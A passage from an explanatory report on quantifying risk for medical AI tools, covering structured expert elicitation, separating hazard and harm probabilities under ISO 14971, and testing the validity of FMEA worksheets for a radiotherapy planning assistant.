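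The prior matters even more when there are no failures at all. Winkler and colleagues discuss a new contrast agent for X-rays that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, where the old agent had caused them in 0.15%. Their prior for the new agent also had an average of 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the rate was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, their estimate fell sevenfold, to 0.022%. Yet an agent as risky as the old one would cause no serious reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time. The estimate fell so far because the prior put most of its weight on rates very close to zero, and the absence of reactions favoured those rates. Winkler and colleagues argue for stating such beliefs candidly. That lets a critic object to the prior, but a hospital should be wary of a prior that gives strong reassurance after a short run without reactions, which could be luck.

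### Asking experts in a structured way

When tests can't show how often a failure will occur, a team can still carefully ask its experts to estimate it. In the Delphi method, the oldest structured approach, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's anonymous answers, and then revise their own over several rounds.

Cooke's classical model also tests the experts. The facilitator mixes the real questions with calibration questions, also called seed questions, whose answers the facilitator knows but the experts don't. In a radiotherapy clinic, one might be "Of our last 1,000 plans, how many had a prescription error that the second check caught?" The answers can also become known during the study, according to *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, so a clinic could ask its experts to predict next month's test results.

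For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, usually chosen so that the truth should fall below the low value one time in 20 and above the high value equally often. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, on a World Health Organization study, describes two scores, statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy is the probability that an expert whose ranges were sound would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. Informativeness rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could always be right by answering "between 0 and 1,000", but the answer would be useless. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Accuracy affects the weight more, because it can differ a thousandfold between experts, while informativeness seldom differs much.

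The weights given to experts can be very uneven. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine clinicians answered 14 calibration questions before estimating how likely frail patients were to die within 30 days. Only two, both surgeons in training, were well calibrated, and together they received 93% of the weight. The weighted estimates ranged from 12% to 51%, compared with 21% to 63% when all nine clinicians were weighted equally.

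The Sheffield approach, known as SHELF, relies on discussion instead of scores. Experts first write down their own estimates in private. The facilitator then shows all the estimates to the group, the experts explain their differences, and they agree on a range that an impartial observer of the discussion might accept. The discussion brings out reasons that a formula would leave out, such as one physicist's knowledge of a software change. However, the method depends on a facilitator who can stop the most senior person from deciding the answer, and a team that skips the private estimates loses the main protection against experts deferring to one another. The method also has no built-in test of how well the group estimates.

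### Whether weighting by performance helps

At first, the published record appears to strongly favour Cooke's performance weights over equal weights. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reviews 33 professional studies, and performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them. They also did so in 44 of 45 earlier comparisons.

But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that those 45 comparisons used the same seed questions and the same formula both to set the weights and to judge them, so the experts who had done best on those questions were bound to look good. The result in the 33 studies is also "in-sample", and the review accepts that a test on new questions is rarely possible, because nobody learns the answers to the real questions. The best available substitute is to set the weights on some of the seed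 questions and test them on the rest.

*Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) used data from 530 experts on 580 seed questions, which have known answers. It found that a panel's median estimates were more accurate when experts were weighted by their performance on such questions than when they were weighted equally. Cooke invented the method, so independent tests would be useful. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated panels of eight experts, weighted the experts using 20 seed questions, and scored the panels on 40 new ones. Plain performance weights reduced the error score by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. Weights optimised for the panel's score on the seed questions went almost entirely to one or two experts and brought little or no improvement.

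The number of calibration questions is also disputed. WHO's facilitators note in *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* that studies typically use eight to fifteen, and that adding more has not changed the experts' weights much. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites critics who think ten are too few to show whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. It also cites several studies in which equal weights did about as well as performance-based weights, or only slightly worse.

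Performance weights probably help when a panel includes some poor judges, but make little difference when all the judges are good. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that, in panels of language models, simple averaging was competitive when all the models were strong but fragile when some were unreliable. In an FMEA team of three or four, optimised weights could easily let one person decide every score. Such a team would do better to ask the calibration questions, report the result with both equal and unoptimised performance weights, and investigate if the two differ much. Even without weighting, the answers would show whether the team's ranges are too narrow.

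### Recent uses for AI risks

Researchers now use these methods for AI risks much larger than a faulty treatment plan. In the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from 24 types of AI risk would be over five years, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks experts for smaller judgements, such as how much a language model would help an attacker at one step of a cyberattack. Experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. They also do calibration exercises, and experienced forecasters question their reasoning. A clinic could ask for the same four answers with little effort.

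The work of collecting expert estimates grows quickly, though. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) relied on a convenience sample of nine cybersecurity experts, and a single ransomware risk model required 50 estimates from each, with ranges and reasons. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tried replacing the expert panel with language models, partly to avoid this work. Jackson and colleagues report interest in the idea but also worry that it has had little validation. Several copies of one language model would also tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence that their estimates are accurate.

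Hospitals have more material for seed questions than these projects do. A radiotherapy department can draw on years of plan checks, whereas few questions about catastrophic AI misuse have settled answers.

### Assuming that the software will fail

Makers of medical software often assume that a software failure will happen instead of estimating how often it will. Medical Device HQ's *Medical device software risk management and IEC 62304 terminology*, by a member of the team that writes the software standard IEC 62304, explains that the assessor makes this assumption before considering any controls. The assessor still judges how severe the harm would be and how likely the failure is to cause it, since that depends on things outside the software, such as whether a clinician acts on a wrong dose.

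The convention suits software faults, which, unlike bearing failures, have no steady rate to estimate. It also prevents a team under pressure to launch from making a dangerous fault look acceptable by guessing that it is rare. The team has to find a control for the fault instead.

The drawback is that this assumption makes severe faults look alike. Medical Device HQ accepts that it inevitably makes some risks unacceptable at first, and suggests reducing them by removing unnecessary functions, separating functions from one another and following a good development process. But a team with limited time also needs to know which risks to reduce first.

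Suppose every software fault in the 2019 worksheet got an occurrence score of 10 and the other scores stayed the same. The RPN of a fault that creates the beams away from the aiming point would rise from 54 to 540, and those of three other faults would rise from 50 to 500. The misplaced beam edge, which the physicists expected in more than one plan in 20, already had a 10, so it would stay at 280. It would then rank below the other four, which they expected in one plan in 10,000.

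A sensible compromise is to use the assumption to decide which failures need a control, and the measured rates to decide which to work on first. The measured rates deserve more weight for learned tasks such as contouring, where errors happen often enough to measure, than for rare bugs in ordinary code.

### Recording the evidence beside each score

Touzet and colleagues recommend that people who model AI risks report their uncertainty explicitly. Doing this in an FMEA requires two extra columns, which are filled in here for four rows from the 2019 analysis.

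| Failure | Occurrence score | Evidence | Scores the evidence allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam edge misplaced by the algorithm | 10 | Count from about 500 past scans | 9 or 10 |
| Any software fault seen twice | 6 | Count from about 500 past scans | 4 to 8 |
| Prescription in the plan does not match the order | 1 | Judgement, with no failures in about 500 past scans | 1 to 7 |
| No comprehensive review by the physician | 3 | Judgement alone | Unknown until somebody measures it |

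The note beside each score should also give the software version, the kind of patients, the date and the names of the people who made the judgement. Kisling and colleagues planned to revise their FMEA as testing continued, which is much easier when the next team can see where each score came from.

The range also shows where more testing would be worth the money. If the threshold for action is an RPN of 125, as in the tool's second analysis, the misplaced beam edge needs attention whether its occurrence score is 9 or 10. The mismatched prescription's RPN could be anywhere from 50 to 350, so the team should either test it further or treat it as above the threshold.

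## Separating the likelihood of the hazard from the likelihood of its consequences

An occurrence score describes how often something goes wrong, but most errors hurt nobody because a colleague spots them or the patient is lucky. To estimate the risk of harm, a team also has to estimate the probability that a colleague will catch the error and the probability that the patient will escape harm if nobody does.

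### Two ways to confuse them

The most common scoring mistake is pairing the frequency of a failure with the worst harm it could cause. A team might rate wrong treatment margins "frequent", because staff mistype one most weeks, and "catastrophic", because a patient could die of a cancer that the beam missed. Each rating is defensible on its own, but combining them implies that these errors kill a patient most weeks.

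The usual forms make it easy to confuse the likelihood of a hazard with the likelihood of its consequences. The FMEA template in Elahi's *Safety Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2022) has a score for how often a failure occurs and a top severity grade for failures whose effect "can be death", but no column for how often those failures cause death. The detection score covers the chance that nobody notices the failure, but not the chance that an unnoticed failure does harm. Elahi has a separate form for assessing risk, so this omission matters most to a team that treats its FMEA as the whole assessment.

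A team that overstates risks by giving the top rating to every failure that could conceivably kill someone can't tell which to work on first, and may neglect milder harms. Van Vroonhoven, in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, advises manufacturers to consider every harm, because a less severe one may be likely enough to pose the greater risk.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a failure is rare because the harm is rare. A manager who sees no injury reports for five years may conclude that wrong margins are rare, even though reviewers catch them every month. I think this mistake is the more dangerous one, because the manager may then cut the reviewing time that kept the harm rare. It is also easy to make in radiotherapy, because a cancer that returns years later looks much the same whether or not the margin was wrong.

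### P1 and P2

The medical device standard ISO 14971 describes a way to keep the two likelihoods apart. P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that the hazardous situation leads to harm. The probability of harm, P, is their product:

P = P1 × P2

Severity stays separate. Van Vroonhoven, who led the working group behind the standard, describes the split as helpful but not mandatory.

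P1 includes everything that has to go wrong before anyone is exposed to the hazard. The 2007 edition of the standard, reprinted in Department of Standards Malaysia's *Medical devices* (2009), gives the example of a blood test. The device has to give a wrong result, and then two human checks have to fail. The laboratory has to miss the error, and the physician has to miss it too and act on the result. Only then is the patient in a hazardous situation, which may or may not lead to harm.

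### An illustrative event tree

An event tree starts from one event and branches at each later point where more than one outcome is possible. This one follows a year's treatment plans at an imaginary group of radiotherapy clinics, and all its numbers are illustrative.

- The clinics order 10,000 plans.
  - 9,950 have the right margin.
  - 50 (0.5%) have a wrong margin.
    - Reviewers catch 30 of these, and the clinics correct them.
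    - Reviewers miss 20 (40%), and the clinics treat those patients with the wrong margin.
      - 18 patients come to no harm.
      - 2 patients (one in ten) are harmed.

The hazardous situation begins when a patient lies down to be treated with the wrong plan. This happens to 20 patients in 10,000, so the probability of the hazardous situation (P1) is 0.002. Two of those 20 are harmed, so the probability that the situation leads to harm (P2) is 0.1. The overall probability of harm is P1 × P2 = 0.0002, or one patient in 5,000.

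Changing one factor at a time shows what each control could achieve.

| Change | Wrong plans | Patients treated with a wrong margin | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 2 |
| The order form blocks half of the wrong entries | 25 | 10 | 1 |
| Reviewers miss 20% instead of 40% | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| Checks during treatment halve the chance of harm | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| The order form blocks nine in ten wrong entries | 5 | 2 | 0.2 |
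| Nobody reviews the plans | 50 | 50 | 5 |

Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the harm. The most effective control is therefore the one that can reduce its factor by the largest proportion. A form that accepts only the clinic's standard margins, unless a physician overrides it, might stop nine in ten typing errors. Reviewers would have to cut their miss rate from 40% to 4% to achieve the same reduction in harm. This comparison assumes that reviewers stay equally alert when errors become rarer.

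The last row gives the value of the existing review, which prevents three injuries a year. A perfect review would prevent two more.

P2 has to reflect only the errors that get past the reviewers, who probably catch the worst ones more often. Suppose that half of the 50 errors are gross and half are subtle, and that reviewers miss 10% of the gross ones and 70% of the subtle ones. The overall miss rate is still 40%. If 40% of the missed gross errors and 6% of the missed subtle ones harm a patient, about two patients a year are harmed, as before. A team that averaged the 40% and the 6% would set P2 at 23% and predict that between four and five patients a year would be harmed.

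### Where the overseer's check belongs

In this example, human review is part of P1 because it takes place before the patient is exposed. This classification depends on where the team decides the hazardous situation begins. In the 2007 edition's example of a high-voltage terminal with its cover off, a team could decide that the hazardous situation begins when the cover is missing, or only when somebody touches the terminal.

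A radiotherapy team could likewise decide that the hazardous situation begins as soon as a wrong plan exists. P1, the likelihood of the hazard, would then be 0.005. P2, the likelihood of its consequences, would be 0.04, which is the 40% miss rate multiplied by the 10% chance of harm. The product is still 0.0002.

Teams also differ over which event in the causal chain to call the hazard. For an AI system with a human overseer, the simplest precaution is to write down all three factors (the system's error rate, the overseer's miss rate and the chance of harm) before grouping them into P1 and P2.

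Checks are grouped by when they happen, regardless of who does them. Clinics spread radiotherapy over many sessions, so a physicist who checks the charts during treatment may find a wrong margin after the patient has had several sessions. That check can still prevent harm, but it belongs in P2 because the patient has already been exposed.

### How the car standard divides the problem

In a moving car, most human oversight comes after exposure has begun. If a lane-keeping system steers towards an oncoming car, the people in both cars are in danger before the driver can grab the wheel. The driver's chance of correcting the steering in time is therefore part of P2.

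ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, gives that chance a score of its own. Engineers rate each dangerous malfunction on three scales:

- Severity is how badly it could injure someone.
- Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. For the lane-keeping system, that could mean driving on a road with oncoming traffic.
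- Controllability is how likely the driver or another person is to avoid the injury, for which the standard has set classes.

The car-safety ratings for severity, exposure and controllability don't measure how often a malfunction occurs. Engineers assume that it will occur and use the ratings to decide how rigorously they must guard against it. In medical-device risk assessment, P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that the situation leads to harm. Exposure would belong in P1 and controllability in P2, but P1 would also need a failure rate, so engineers can't convert a car rating directly into a medical one.

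Scoring controllability separately lets readers see how much an assessment relies on the driver, but it does not make the score accurate. In *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a report for the US road safety agency, Van Eikema Hommes (2016) suggested designing experiments to collect better data on both exposure and controllability.

### Counting the same check twice

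If the review can be counted in either P1 or P2, two people filling in a form can easily count it in both. One sets P1 at 0.002 because reviewers catch 60% of wrong margins, and the other sets P2 at 0.04 for the same reason. The product is 0.00008, which gives an estimate of fewer than one injured patient a year instead of two.

OpenRegulatory's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a template for makers of medical software, shows how this could happen. Its example is an imaginary app that predicts whether a user has Covid. P1, the chance that a user feels healthy but is infected, is 0.01. P2 is 0.1, on the assumption that only one user in ten will blindly trust the app and stay at home while the disease gets worse. P2 therefore already accounts for users' scepticism, and a manufacturer who later reduced P1 because "users will double-check the result" would count it twice.

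Double counting can also come from the data. Suppose a clinic audits plans that have already passed review and finds wrong margins in 0.5% of them. Reviewers missed all of these errors, so multiplying 0.5% by the 40% miss rate would understate the risk by more than half.

Assessors can also let likelihood into the severity rating. If they call a wrong margin "moderate" because somebody usually notices it, they have counted the reviewer in the severity rating and will probably count the same reviewer again in the likelihood. The 2007 edition says that descriptions of severity should contain no element of probability.

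Van Vroonhoven discourages manufacturers from estimating a device's risk as if a control that is always part of its design were absent. This makes sense for a limit built into an order form, which works the same way every day, but not for human review, which can lapse when a department is busy and may not exist at a clinic without a physicist. The reviewers' miss rate should be reported separately, so that a clinic without review can set it to 100%.

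### One hazard, several harms

In the example, two patients a year are harmed, but the harms need not be equally severe. Suppose that of every 100 patients treated with a wrong margin, nine have a recurrence that further treatment controls and one has a fatal recurrence. Van Vroonhoven advises treating such outcomes as separate risks, so the hazard gets two rows.

| Harm | P1 | P2 | Probability of harm | Patients per 10,000 plans |
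|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence that further treatment controls | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.00018 | 1.8 |
| Fatal recurrence | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.00002 | 0.2 |

Each patient appears once, under the worst harm suffered, so the two probabilities add up to the original 0.0002.

The fatal row shows the size of both mistakes described earlier. Worst-case pairing treats all 50 wrong plans a year as fatal, although only one death is expected every five years, so it overstates the risk of death by a factor of 250. A manager who looked only at deaths would think that wrong margins occurred once in five years, and would understate their frequency by the same factor.

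A team can divide a hazard into so many separate rows that each one looks acceptable. Van Vroonhoven notes that several small risks can combine into an unexpectedly big one, and the standard requires manufacturers to judge all the remaining risks together. Keeping the total beside the rows makes that easier.

### Can anyone estimate the two numbers?

Many practitioners doubt the value of separating P1 from P2. In *Probability of Occurrence*, an online discussion among regulatory specialists, Bills (2023) writes that P1 and P2 began as a teaching aid to explain why the probability of a failure differs from the probability of harm. Dan O'Leary, another participant, calls the concept "pedagogical and not practical". In his example, an electrician repairs a wall outlet and forgets to replace the cover plate. He asks how anyone would estimate the chance that she forgets, or the chance that the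 next person touches a live wire. O'Leary would estimate P directly, as a range whose top is about ten times its bottom.

He also objects that P1 and P2 are really ranges, and that ranges are hard to multiply. The difficulty of multiplying them is a weak objection, because a spreadsheet can draw thousands of random values from each range and multiply those. The lack of data is a real problem. To measure P2 for wrong margins, researchers would have to follow the affected patients for years and compare them with correctly treated patients, because some cancers come back even after correct treatment.

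But estimating P directly requires the same knowledge. An expert who says "about one in 5,000" has still guessed how often the error gets through and how often it causes harm, and nobody else can see either guess.

A single broad range can also hide the entire effect of human review. On one scale in the 2007 edition, harm is "probable" if its probability is at least one in 10,000 but below one in 1,000. The example's probability of 0.0002 falls in that range. If the clinics stopped human review, it would rise to 0.0005, which is still "probable".

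O'Leary suggests checking the estimate afterwards by dividing the year's reported harms by the number of uses. That could work for a device with millions of uses, but a clinic that orders 500 plans a year would expect one harmed patient in ten years. The clinic would see two or three wrong margins every year, though, and could measure how many of them its reviewers miss.

In a parallel thread, also called *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), Edward Panek asks whether good probability estimates would change anything, such as whether he would adjust his controls if he learned that a hazardous situation led to harm only 0.01% of the time. In the radiotherapy example, he probably should. With P2 at 0.01% instead of 10%, the clinics would expect one injury in 500 years, and their physicists could spend the time on something else.

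Kevin Randall points out in the same thread that when one probability is unknown, a team can cautiously set it to 1. With P2 at 1, the probability of harm in the example is 0.002, as though all 20 wrongly treated patients were harmed. This is pessimistic, but it still uses what the clinics know about typing errors and reviewers. The final draft of the new machine-learning guidance for medical devices, CEN's *Medical devices* (2026), recommends a cruder fallback, which is to go by severity alone if the manufacturer can't estimate the probability of harm. Van Eikema Hommes made a similar suggestion for cars. A team that does this when only P2 is missing ignores a P1 it could have measured. According to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), the guidance rarely explains how to put numbers on the hazards it lists, so it gives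 little help with measuring either probability.

According to Medical Device HQ, assessors who assume that software will fail set only P1 to 1. If a software fault caused the wrong margins, P1 would therefore start at 1 and the probability of harm at 0.1. Once the team counted the review, P1 would fall to 0.4 and the probability of harm to 0.04.

The best reason to separate the two likelihoods is that it shows which number is a guess. In OpenRegulatory's template, one control, checking the app against test data, is assumed to reduce the probability a hundredfold, and the template's author admits to making that number up. A reader can challenge the figure because it has its own column. In the radiotherapy example, the clinics could get the 0.5% by comparing orders with their protocols, and the 40% by testing their reviewers. The one-in-ten chance of harm would still be a judgement, which the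 clinics could ask oncologists to make using the structured methods described earlier.

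## Checking whether the assessment is valid

A worksheet that gives every guess its own column makes the guesses easy to challenge. But the team that filled it in has already listed every failure it could think of, so testing the assessment requires other people and other records.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, ran what they describe as the first formal tests of FMEA's validity, at an English hospital trust. They distinguished four types of validity:

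- Face validity means that the analysis looks right to someone who knows the work.
- Content validity means that the list of failures covers everything it should.
- Criterion validity means that the findings agree with another measure of the same thing, such as incident reports.
- Construct validity means that the theory behind the method holds up. For FMEA, they took that theory to be that the risk priority number (RPN) ranks failures correctly, and rejected it because the scores cannot meaningfully be multiplied.

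### Five checks

A hospital can run all of these checks before an AI tool goes into use.

1. Watch the work. An observer who has not seen the team's process map follows staff through the job and draws a second map. The map might say "physicist reviews plan" where the observer sees a physicist read the dose figures and skip the outlines.
2. Have a second team repeat the analysis blind, with the same start and end points and the same scales, but without seeing the first team's list.
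3. Ask outsiders what is missing. They should know the work but belong to neither team.
4. Compare the list with past incidents, and count those that match no listed failure. A new tool has no incidents of its own, but many of the Radiation Planning Assistant's listed failures also occur in manual planning, so a clinic's old reports are relevant.
5. Vary the scores, and see whether the ranking or the list of failures that need action changes.

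Whoever compares the lists should decide in advance what counts as a match, because the results depend on it.

### Two teams, one process

*Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, a doctoral thesis (Shebl, 2010), gives the fullest account of the hospital work. Two teams analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing if the dose is too high. Each team had seven members, including at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse, and met four times for 90 minutes. The teams came from two London hospitals with the same antibiotic guidelines, and they had the same facilitators and scoring scales.

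Both teams' process maps contained the same main steps as the flowchart Shebl had drawn herself before the meetings, when she shadowed pharmacists on the wards for two weeks and spent two days in the laboratories. The differences in detail reflected who was on each team. The team with a laboratory manager made laboratory analysis a separate step, and the team with four pharmacists included two pharmacy reviews.

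The lists of failures were much less consistent. Each team found 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists, and the two teams gave different RPNs to every one of those 17.

| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Failures listed | 50 | 50 |
| Lowest and highest RPN | 12 and 168 | 32 and 576 |
| Total RPN of the 17 shared failures | 1,165 | 4,518 |
| Failures with an RPN of 168 or more | 3 | 34 |
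| Recommendations (9 in common) | 26 | 39 |

The two teams' lists of the five worst failures did not overlap, which suggests that the second team was not simply scoring every failure higher. The second team's list included giving the drug at the wrong time and giving it at the wrong rate, each with an RPN of 576. The first team gave each of them 100. A hospital that acted only on RPNs above 200 would not have acted on any failure on the first team's list.

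Only two teams of volunteers assessed one process, so the overlap of 17 could be unusually low or high. Shebl had also hoped each team would rescore its failures later, but the members did not have time. Some of the disagreement between the teams may therefore be inconsistency that a single team would show if it scored the same failures twice.

### Do professional risk analysts agree better?

None of the hospital staff had taken part in an FMEA before. European researchers have run similar comparisons with specialists. CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, records an early one on an ammonia store. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a later one, in which seven teams assessed the same ammonia storage plant. Its largest tank held 15,000 tonnes at −33°C. The teams received the same documents,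 visited the site together and agreed on common assumptions.

The teams produced very different estimates of how often the same accidents would happen, but those that ranked accidents by probability largely agreed on the order. Teams that used a deterministic approach, which does not rank accidents by how likely they are, could reach completely different conclusions about which accidents mattered most.

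The agreement on ranking is encouraging, but the teams shared more information than two hospitals normally would, and the project did not analyse human and managerial factors in detail. Those factors matter most for an AI tool that relies on a reviewer.

Lauridsen and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise on system reliability, in which each team's error range was significantly narrower than the spread between teams. If a team estimates "between one in 500 and one in 2,000", that range reflects the team's own uncertainty, and a second team's estimate may well fall outside it.

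### Estimating what both teams missed

The overlap between two lists of failures can give a rough estimate of how many failures are on neither. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They net some fish, mark them and put them back, then net a second sample. If a third of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a third of the fish in the lake.

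In the antibiotic study, the second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34%. If it also found 34% of all the failures there were, its own 50 are 34% of the total, which must be about 147:

total = (first list × second list) ÷ overlap = (50 × 50) ÷ 17 ≈ 147

Together the teams found 83 different failures (50 + 50 − 17), so by this estimate they missed about 64. Chance alone gives the estimated total a 95% interval of roughly 100 to 185.

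The calculation assumes that both teams searched the same fixed set of failures, that they worked independently, that every failure was equally easy to find, and that the researcher matched the lists correctly. Failures almost certainly differ in how easy they are to find, because some are obvious to everyone and others only to people who have seen them happen.

Suppose the process really had 270 possible failures, 30 of them obvious and 240 obscure. Each team had a two-in-three chance of listing any given obvious failure and a one-in-eight chance of listing any given obscure one. Each team would then list about 20 obvious failures and 30 obscure ones, making 50. About 13 of the obvious failures and four of the obscure ones would appear on both lists, making 17. These are the same figures as in the hospital study, but the true total is 270 instead of 147.

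Teams that think alike therefore make the estimate too low, because they find the same failures and overlook the same ones. Two teams with identical lists of 50 would give an estimate of 50, as though nothing were missing. Two physicists who trained together and learned the tool from the same manual could produce nearly identical lists.

The estimate can be too high if the teams have different expertise. If one team knows the laboratory and the other knows the pharmacy, their lists will overlap less than chance would predict. The estimate also depends on how failures are matched between the lists. Shebl sometimes paired one team's failure with two or more of the other's, because the teams had described the work in different levels of detail. With 12 matches the estimate would have been 208, and with 25 it would have been 100.

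So 147 is too rough a figure to plan around. But if a team has found 50 failures and a second team found only 17 of them, the first team should not treat its list as complete.

### Asking people outside the team

Shebl and colleagues sent the finished analyses to the 56 professionals who had been invited to join a team but had not taken part. After three weeks of reminders, three had replied, all senior doctors. One was satisfied, and one questioned the scoring scales.

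The third, a doctor who had seen only the first team's analysis, named several missing failures, such as not checking for allergies. In the thesis, this doctor also says that the most common failing, in their experience, is that doctors interpret a blood level without checking when the patient had the last dose. The second team had listed a very similar failure, not recording when the blood sample was taken, among its five worst.

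Three replies can show that a list has gaps, but the doctor's satisfaction with the other list is weak evidence that it had no gaps. A clinic would probably learn more from talking to one experienced planner for half an hour than from emailing a worksheet to 56 people.

A team can also compare its list of failures with published analyses. In *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy*, Sarchosoglou, Genitsarios and colleagues (2026) combined ten earlier studies into a database of 419 distinct failures. Users soon submitted 14 more, several of them new. The toolkit's chatbot is less dependable. It suggested plausible remedies, but all seven answers that the developers formally assessed contained hallucinations, mostly invented or overly specific references to guidelines.

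### What language models added to the radiotherapy analysis

In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) looked for failures that two earlier expert analyses of the Radiation Planning Assistant had both missed. A team of physicists, software developers and quality engineers used four language models. Each member chose a model and wrote their own prompts, and some supplied the Assistant's user guides.

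The models proposed 190 failures. The team rejected 44 as too vague, implausible or irrelevant and removed 67 duplicates, which left 79 that neither earlier analysis had listed. The experts then gave these their own scores, without looking at the models' scores during the discussion. Only three had an RPN above 125, the threshold from the tool's second analysis:

- Users skip a quality check because they assume the tool has already done it (RPN 360).
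- Each person assumes that a colleague is responsible for checking (256).
- Nobody has the job of checking the contours (192).

All three involve unclear responsibility for the human check that the tool's safety depends on. Two user groups in South Africa thought these failures were possible. They said their own clinics had safeguards, since physicists check the plans and oncologists do a final review, but agreed that staff could become complacent if they believed the tool had checked everything.

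The first failure resembles one that the second analysis had already listed, "necessary physics QA not performed", and attributed to automation bias. Nair and colleagues count theirs separately because its cause is confusion about who does what. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, since warning people against overtrusting the tool would not tell them whose job the check is. But a stricter reader could treat the two as the same failure and not count theirs as new.

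The models were much less useful for scoring. Their mean RPN for the 79 failures was 110, while the experts' was 36. The models rated severity at 7.3 on average against the experts' 4.1, and detection at 5.4 against 2.8. The rankings also differed. For two failures picked at random, the models and the experts would agree on which was worse about 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Nobody has measured how often these failures happen, so the gap does not prove that the experts were right. The experts had all worked with the tool for at least three years, which could have made them too comfortable with it.

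A language model therefore works well as an inexpensive source of outside ideas. It can suggest failures that people have stopped noticing, and experts can discard the bad suggestions. It is a poor substitute for a second team, though, because the experts still decide which suggestions to keep.

### Comparing the list with incidents

For the antibiotic study, Shebl and colleagues searched three years of the trust's incident reports and found 52 that involved the two drugs. They excluded reports outside the scope of the analyses, such as those on children and dialysis patients, which left 22. Thirteen matched a failure that the teams had listed. The other nine were two prescriptions for the wrong route and seven omitted doses. Omitted doses were the most common type of incident in the reports, but neither team had listed them.

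Both teams had listed some causes of an omitted dose, such as a drug being out of stock, so a more generous reader might have counted a few of the seven as matches. But the 14 professionals had spent six hours per team on the process without writing down that a patient might not get the drug. A team assessing an AI tool could similarly overlook an alert that never appears, because it is easier to examine the outputs a system produces than to notice missing ones.

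The teams' scores did not match the reports either. The people who reported the incidents rated the harm as none or minor, while the teams had mostly given similar failures a severity of 5 to 7 out of 10. The teams expected most of the failures at least monthly, while the reporters mostly expected a repeat about once a year. Shebl's thesis gives correlations of −0.17 for severity and −0.09 for probability, neither of which is statistically distinguishable from zero. (The journal article prints 0.42 and 0.77, which are the p-values.)

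The incident reports are a poor standard for judging the teams, even though these figures make the teams look too pessimistic. The reporters knew how each case had turned out, whereas the teams may have imagined the worst. Staff also leave most errors unreported. Shebl and colleagues cite one study in which voluntary reports picked up only 1% of prescribing errors. At the trust itself, a four-week audit in 2006 found that nine of 19 patients on gentamicin had an incorrect first dose, yet the incident database contained only two reports matching "wrong dose prescribed" for the three years from January 2006.

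Shebl also counted some failures directly in one hospital's laboratory and wards, and the teams sometimes looked too optimistic by comparison. One score implied that the monitoring instructions would be missing from one patient's chart in 15,000, but they were missing from 10 of 68 charts, about 2,200 times as often. For failure to act on an abnormal blood result, one team's score implied a rate of one in 15,000 and the other's implied one in eight, while Shebl found a rate of one in 15.

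Incident reports are therefore good evidence that a failure is missing from the list, but a lack of reports is poor evidence that a listed failure is rare. A clinic has to count how often a failure happens to test its occurrence score. Even a small sample can reveal a large error, as the 68 charts did.

### Varying the scores

This check needs only a spreadsheet. The table lists the five highly ranked failures from the 2019 analysis of the Radiation Planning Assistant described earlier and one failure from the 2026 study. For the 2019 failures, it uses the scores after the new checks. The last column shows the lowest and highest RPN each failure could have if one of its three scores changed by one point.

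| Failure | RPN | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming point misread | 315 | 252 to 378 |
| No comprehensive review by the physician | 300 | 200 to 400 |
| Beam edge misplaced by the algorithm | 280 | 210 to 350 |
| Default prescription left in by mistake | 252 | 189 to 315 |
| Scan too narrow | 240 | 192 to 288 |
| Contours biased for specific ethnic groups (2026) | 105 | 70 to 140 |

The order of the first five means very little, because raising or lowering the occurrence score of the missing physician review by one point would move it to the top or the bottom of the five. But all five stay above 125, so a team using that threshold would act on all of them. The biased contours fall below the threshold, but one more point for severity or detection would lift them above it, so the decision to leave them alone depends on a distinction the experts probably can't make reliably.

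Changing a score by one point is a mild test, since Shebl's two teams gave "wrong patient gets the drug" RPNs of 12 and 168. If the worksheet records the range of scores that the evidence allows, the team should vary the score across that range. It should also raise every score by a point, as a more pessimistic team might. In Shebl's example, this changes the RPNs of two failures from 25 and 27 to 72 and 64, which reverses their ranking.

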